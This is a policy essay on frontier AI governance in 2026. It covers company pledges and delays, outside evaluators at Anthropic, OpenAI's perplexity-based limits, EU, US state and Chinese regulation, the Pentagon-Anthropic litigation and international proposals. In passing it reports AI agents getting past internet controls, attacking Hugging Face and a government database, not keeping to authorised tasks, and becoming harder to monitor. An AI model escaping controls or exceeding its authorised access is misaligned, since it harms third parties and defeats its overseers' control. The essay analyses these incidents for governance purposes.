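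He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. The models of 2026 can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he now thinks researchers could use an extra year or two well. This is a fair point about research, but waiting for dangerous models before slowing down also meant waiting until companies had far more revenue to lose.

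Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI promised to match it, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips for this work, also disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

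Anthropic has carried out at least part of its promise. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and many of the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. They can publish their findings about risks and incidents without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model design details, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's consent to publish.

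These terms improve on those of an earlier METR investigation. Between August 12 and October 29, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic could censor unpublished information in METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

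Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers cannot tell which reason mattered more.

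Anthropic's scaling policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. METR can say so publicly, but Anthropic decides what its policy requires. Evaluators can provide verification, but holding a company accountable would also require someone with the power to act on their findings.

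The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says neither has given them the same full access as an employee, because doing so is inconvenient and both have secrets to protect. Either company could also end the arrangement, though having to explain why its inspectors had left would deter it somewhat.

### A cancelled release and the White House Accord

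OpenAI had another escape within ten days of Amodei's essay, when an agent in a training exercise got past the controls on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) lists this among several incidents behind OpenAI's decision to suspend the training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI later said the pause came at "a real competitive cost", but it has not published a figure.

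Days later, on September 28, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the tasks its users had authorised. Outsiders can check that a product has not gone on sale, but they cannot check the tests behind the decision. OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned that autumn, though the loss may have been brief. By November 22, its chart of training progress included GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model after that.

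Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 17 days after a single company had pledged to accept outside scrutiny. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but a signatory could abandon it without a legal penalty, and each hires its own auditor. The companies have given up little so far. They have until December 31 to appoint the auditors, so it was too soon in early December to say whether any of them had broken the promise.

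### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company was delaying the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic first wanted to improve its security and its control over the model's behaviour. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also sets out principles for a law on frontier AI.

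Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to make later models more capable. Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

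Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. The real loss should be smaller, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although funds that track the MSCI share indexes also had to buy them that day.

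The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It adds that the company kept releasing products on time. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the flotation.

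The same post contains the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had told prospective investors in an October 26 filing that it was putting off pretraining by more than a month to protect its models from theft. A company that lies in such a filing risks lawsuits and penalties, so the filing gave outsiders some assurance that an essay would not have, though securities law does not oblige Anthropic to keep waiting.

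### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on November 22 that developers agree on a limit to their models' ability and stay within it until they could monitor the models better. His essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests measuring ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. If a model assigns two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. A perfect predictor would score 0. The middle column below converts OpenAI's scores into probabilities (as a geometric mean), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

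| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

Small improvements in the score have come with large changes in what models can do, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki sees this as a reason to agree on a limit before models reach the next range of scores.

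Perplexity has serious gaps as a measure, and Pachocki lists several himself. Companies test on different data, and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Microsoft's head of AI says that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time, which is why Pachocki wants to combine it with other tests.

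Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a company proposal on November 30, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would be whether a developer can still monitor what its models are doing. OpenAI has already given something up for the idea by publishing figures that help its rivals judge its progress, and it cannot take those figures back.

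However, OpenAI has not committed to stopping at any particular point. Pachocki named no first limit and no date (Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). His essay also did not say who would check whether a company had met the conditions for going further, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman hopes the companies will discuss the measure as part of their promise under the Accord to set common safety standards.

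Politics may explain some of the timing. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, and companies that expect a law have a reason to propose its terms. Common limits would also help OpenAI and Anthropic commercially by slowing rivals that were trying to catch up.

### How far the companies can reform themselves

Supporters of company reform can point to its speed. Less than five months after the attack on Hugging Face, two companies had paused training, one had cancelled a release, and outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic. The American chemical industry took years after Bhopal to start its programme, which at first required no outside checks. METR also published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, which suggests that METR has some meaningful independence.

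Amodei argues that good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to accept evaluators fits this account. So does Amodei's claim, quoted in Tech Trenches, that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. But almost all of the evidence comes from Amodei, and the same competition also pushes companies to release better models sooner.

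Competition has limited every step that would have made a company lose its position. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because others would not pause, and in June, according to Tech Trenches, it offered to slow down only if all its rivals did the same. Such an offer is unlikely to take effect, because a single refusal would release everyone. If each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all four would agree would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

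Revenue also affects what companies change. Between them, the two companies postponed training runs and gave up one planned release, but they still sold most of the products that were ready. Anthropic's research sped up while Amodei, its chief executive, was asking the industry to slow down. He wants a law because, he says, self-regulation is not enough when one company that ignores the rules could endanger everybody. Some critics want a stricter law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to the second essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

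The companies changed most after an accident or when an authority could hurt them. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control because two attorneys general could have gone to court, and neither company has since accepted a change that is as hard to undo. The 2026 reforms have lasted only a few months, mostly while the Hugging Face attack was recent. A better test will come when a company has a valuable model ready, its evaluators object, and a rival is about to release something similar.

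### Safer does not mean fairer

Even if all these steps lasted, the same people would still make the decisions. In November Amodei wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. OpenAI says that "society must answer" the question of how far AI should surpass people. But the public had no say in the length of Anthropic's delay, which the company set itself, or in the proposal that OpenAI addressed to other leading laboratories.

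Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed the same omission when Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI but did not offer to stop building it. Fithian proposed instead to stop training new frontier models and negotiate with China. He wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that this "would mean taking power out of industry leaders' hands".

Better control of AI could even make existing power harder to resist. A model that its developer can monitor closely is less likely to escape, but also more likely to do whatever its owner wants. The embedded evaluators check for accidents and broken safety promises. They have no mandate to examine who gets access to the models, what those users pay, or who shares in the profits.

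## What governments have made AI companies do, and who restrains the governments

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because nobody outside the company could enforce it. Laws are harder to abandon, and the European Union, New York, Illinois and California have passed laws that bind frontier AI developers. In 2026 the US government used its powers as a customer and export regulator against Anthropic. Governments can also use their power over AI companies for their own ends.

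### The European Union's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but nobody could punish violations until August 2, 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to do so. Every provider that offers such a model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

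The AI Office can increase the pressure on a company in stages:

1. It requests documents and information.
2. If the answers are not good enough, it evaluates the model itself.
3. It tells the company to correct the problem.
4. It restricts the model's sale in the EU or removes it from the market.

The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million, though it could challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, treats the end of the grace period as a real change in the Commission's power.

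So far the office has only requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

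In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners call on the Commission to go further and use the full range of measures, including fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the unit, and the Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

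Four months is too short to call the law a failure, since regulators normally gather evidence before they fine anyone. But the Commission also has a political reason for caution. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

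The Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so a model that a developer uses only internally may escape them. The Act also doesn't cover military or national security uses, so it restrains companies much more than it restrains European governments.

### New York, Illinois and California

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers fewer companies than the European law and asks less of them.

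| | EU AI Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Any provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced models | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What must they show? | Technical documents and a summary of training content, plus risk assessments for the most advanced models | A safety framework, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
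| Who receives it? | The AI Office, businesses that build on the model and, for the summary, the public | The public and a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| What is the largest penalty? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and removal from the market | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one |

New York's largest fine is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $60 billion. The fine alone would not persuade such a company to delay a valuable model. Disclosure may matter more, because a company that publicly misdescribes its safety work can also face lawsuits from investors and customers.

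Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. This addresses the complaint in the open letter to EU leaders, because someone other than the developer would have to check the developer's claims. The benefit will depend on whether auditors examine results or only management systems, as auditors in the chemical industry did. An auditor paid by the developer it audits also has a reason to be lenient. California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, so states have begun to regulate auditors as well as developers.

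New York's fines and Illinois' audits have no track record yet. Companies promised under the White House Accord to hire auditors, who are due at least a year before those in Illinois.

State laws also face opposition from the Trump administration, which has set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) notes that the administration kept the task force and its other AI powers after the November elections.

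### Congress after the November elections

Congress could replace the state laws with a single national one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Developers want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued at a debate in December that conflicting state rules would burden small firms most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

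The elections strengthened Fiefia's side. Trahan has been rewriting the bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require more incident reporting, and audits of work in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

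Trahan has also drafted a bill that would let people sue developers when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants independent audits before a model's release.

None of this is law, and it may not become law soon. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 67 senators, 11 more than they have. They would also need 290 representatives if every member voted, up to 31 more than they have.

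House committees can investigate without the president's consent. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. From January these leaders will be able to issue subpoenas, which a company will find harder to ignore than a request.

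### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic's dispute was over limits the company had set on the government's use of its AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The company could not enforce these terms technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

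In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on killing people without human control and one on surveillance. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for the first, and it argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance.

On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or spy on the military. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later observed that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump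 ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about legitimacy. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and a company that declines to sell for one purpose has no veto if the customer can buy elsewhere. It is harder to defend making Americans' protection from surveillance depend on a company's terms of sale. Congress could write such limits into law. Until it does, allowing "all lawful uses" protects people only from what existing law forbids.

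Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could try to ruin Anthropic. She also found that the Pentagon had broken the procurement law at issue in her case. Its only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

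The lawsuit had already limited the damage. Government lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. That restriction was much narrower than the one Hegseth had announced.

In Washington, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law concerned a supplier's actions, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented,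 arguing that the law did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while other agencies may still buy it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

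The appeals court's reasoning could affect other safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup. If a built-in refusal can justify excluding a supplier, developers that want military contracts have a reason to leave it out. A presidential memorandum of June 5 gives them another reason. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

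### The Commerce order and pressure on Nvidia

In June 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. It restored Fable 5 around the start of July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

The order limited a private company's power but increased the government's, because officials could now cut off the company's customers abroad.

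American courts were a weaker check here than in the Pentagon dispute. The restriction lasted only weeks for Fable 5, while Anthropic waited six months for Judge Lin's final ruling. If the order rested on export-control law, as seems likely, judges would also have had fewer grounds for reviewing it, because Congress has exempted most actions under that law from the ordinary rules for reviewing agency decisions.

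The government can pressure a company without a formal order. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on November 12 after reports about his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Trump lobbied the board directly, and it reinstated Huang 11 days later, as Lau and colleagues recount. No statute gives a president a say in who runs Nvidia, but the company depends on his administration for export licences.

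Nvidia may also have influence over the government. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating one of Nvidia's large customers for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case passed to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Congress has reason to ask about the transfer, though it doesn't prove regulatory capture. Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, has already published records of the chip sales to China that the Commerce Department had approved, so some of the scrutiny has come from the president's own party.

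### China's control of its developers

China requires more of its developers before release than either the EU or New York does. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if its service could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the developer assembles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

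The system is also fast. China's rules took effect four months after the government published a draft, whereas the EU needed more than five years to go from its first proposal to enforcement against model providers. Chinese developers cannot easily evade the rules. Some of the rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, protect users much as European law does.

But the assessment focuses more on what a model says, including whether it respects "core socialist values", than on whether people could lose control of it. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public. The larger problem is that no independent body restrains the regulator. China's intelligence law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and no Chinese developer could expect to defeat the Communist Party's leaders in court as Anthropic defeated Hegseth in California.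 China has gone furthest in bringing private developers under public control, and that control has directly increased the government's power over its citizens.

The United States has checks on its president, though they are slower and less complete than Anthropic's supporters would want. Judges whom the president cannot dismiss ruled against him, and voters have given the opposition the power to investigate him. All these checks are accountable to Americans, so people elsewhere need another kind of leverage.

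### Whether middle powers can use their markets

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers make safety a condition of access to their markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would admit a model only after mandatory testing and an independent audit. They would also share testing laboratories and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr hope these countries will bring a common programme to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have called for an international AI agency, but the countries could set conditions on market access without waiting for one.

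An example with invented numbers shows why the countries would have to act together. Suppose testing, audits and later launches would cost a developer $1 billion a year, and it earns $300 million a year in each of five countries. If only one country requires these measures, the developer does better to leave and lose $300 million. If all five require them, it would lose $1.5 billion by leaving, so it will comply. But if two drop the requirement, the developer earns only $900 million in the other three and will leave them. Each government therefore has to trust that the others won't drop the requirement in order to get the product sooner.

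A market's size in this sense depends on how much its people pay. India has an enormous number of users, but a developer that earns little from each of them would lose less revenue by leaving than one might expect from the country's population.

The EU has largely solved the problem of individual members giving way, since the AI Act binds all 27 and none can drop it alone. But the EU as a whole has weakened its demands. It postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, by 16 months to December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products now start in August 2028. Technical standards were late, and European companies had complained about the cost. If a rich market with a parliament, courts and its own regulator postpones its rules under pressure, a loose coalition would probably find it harder to keep to its own.

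The same case also partly supports LaForge and Orr. The EU kept to its timetable for regulating general-purpose models, the kind that concerns them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply with the law. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it.

Companies have withheld products from Europe before. In 2023, Meta launched its social network Threads there five months later than in the United States, and in 2024 it kept some of its AI models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Losing access to a frontier model could harm Europeans much more than losing Threads, especially if attackers elsewhere used the model to find flaws in software that European companies, without it, were slower to repair. A coalition could reduce this risk by testing models quickly and letting vetted security teams use them before general release.

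Washington might also retaliate on the companies' behalf. Trump has threatened the EU over fines on American firms, and in June his administration showed it could cut off foreign customers itself. A foreign government can't gain much by threatening to close its market if Washington is willing to cut that market off first. Such a cut-off also hurts the United States, because customers who fear another one will look for Chinese or European suppliers.

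If the plan worked, it would also help countries outside the coalition. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so if testers in Seoul found a fault and the developer fixed it, users in Nairobi would get the fix too, though Kenya would still have no say in what the testers looked for.

Market access gives governments much less leverage over models that a company has not offered for sale. A country that refuses to buy a model can still be harmed if the model escapes during testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the open letter to EU leaders says that AI systems have attacked European computer networks in similar incidents. To reduce that danger, middle powers would have to make market access conditional on how a company builds and tests all its models, including those it does not sell. They would then need inspectors inside American data centres,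 which the US government would have to allow.

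## New international bodies for AI and the proposals of 2026

The international bodies governments have set up so far can study frontier AI and bring officials together to discuss it, but no international body can send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre. In September 2026 a group of presidents, ministers and other leaders asked for an institution that could do more, and President Trump rejected international control of AI the next day.

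### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for all UN members, which companies, researchers and campaign groups can also attend. Both met in July 2026.

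Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can give orders to a government or a company. The panel summarises evidence, and under its mandate it may not prescribe policies. The Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary by its chairs. Both also have little money, since the Assembly asked the UN Secretariat to support them from existing resources. Even so, the United States opposed the panel. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

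The panel has worked quickly by UN standards. On September 21, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, it published a brief on the risk of losing control of AI. The brief described the attack in detail, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) recounts that it also warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Small countries that cannot afford their own experts now have an account that no AI company wrote. But METR had reported on the attack almost a month earlier, and the panel cannot demand a company's records. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, could only encourage experts at AI companies to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

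### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. It would be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries get and use AI. Xi Jinping promoted it to other Pacific leaders that autumn.

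A government in Africa or South-East Asia could have good reasons to join. Chinese companies give away capable models, which appeals to countries that fear being left behind or cut off by the United States.

China would gain new customers for its companies and influence over standards. It would give up very little, because Li's proposal did not provide for inspecting Chinese developers or limiting what they build. The organisation therefore addresses the complaint about unequal access much better than the complaints about danger and consent. The United States has no evident reason to join a body that its main rival designed and hosts, just as the Soviet Union had little reason to join Intelsat.

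### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI directly. Their officials met once under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed it again in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the discussion.

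At a summit that ended on September 25, Trump and Xi agreed to continue these exchanges and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, spoke of keeping AI under human control.

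The arrangement has two members and no independent staff, and it can't compel either member to act. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri similarly argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

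The two governments had promised another exchange by the end of November, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that they had scheduled it for the 27th. It is unclear whether the meeting took place as planned.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. The rule as Bessent described it would also be easy to satisfy, because a general who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds is "involved", and the two leaders did not publicly define a major operation.

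The incident channel could be more useful, but the governments still have to make it work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains what they would need:

1. Each government requires its own AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.
3. Each assigns technical staff to send, receive and assess the warnings.

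The United States has not yet taken the first step nationally, because Congress has passed no law like New York's reporting rule, which starts in January 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover only serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face might not have met that standard.

Other countries are not part of the channel. On September 23, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. If a similar agent entered an Australian hospital's network, the United States would have no duty under this arrangement to tell Australia.

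### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The broadest proposal of the year came from two small countries. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN in New York on September 21. The text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is about a page long. It refers to AI systems that have recently got around safeguards and entered other people's computers, and it makes three demands:

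1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that can set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

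The Call demands mandatory testing from companies, but only a law can make testing mandatory for a company's rivals, and the Call does not ask governments to pass one. Its wording about the new institution is also cautious. The signatories ask others to "explore" creating a body that would "enable" verification, which might mean sending its own inspectors or only publishing a method for national inspectors.

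The signatories left open what the institution could do about a dangerous model. Suppose a company finds during internal tests that its new model can break into most hospital networks. The institution could respond only if governments had already agreed to count this ability as a threshold, and if the company or an evaluator then reported it. The institution would then call a meeting, but the Call doesn't say what the meeting could decide or whether the company would have to stop work in the meantime. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, but the IAEA has a board that can find a country in breach and refer it to the Security Council.

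Still, the power to convene governments could be useful. Governments learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the companies' announcements, and each had to assess it separately. A body that called them together within days could give them all the same facts and make it embarrassing for the responsible government to stay silent.

### Who signed and what they could withhold

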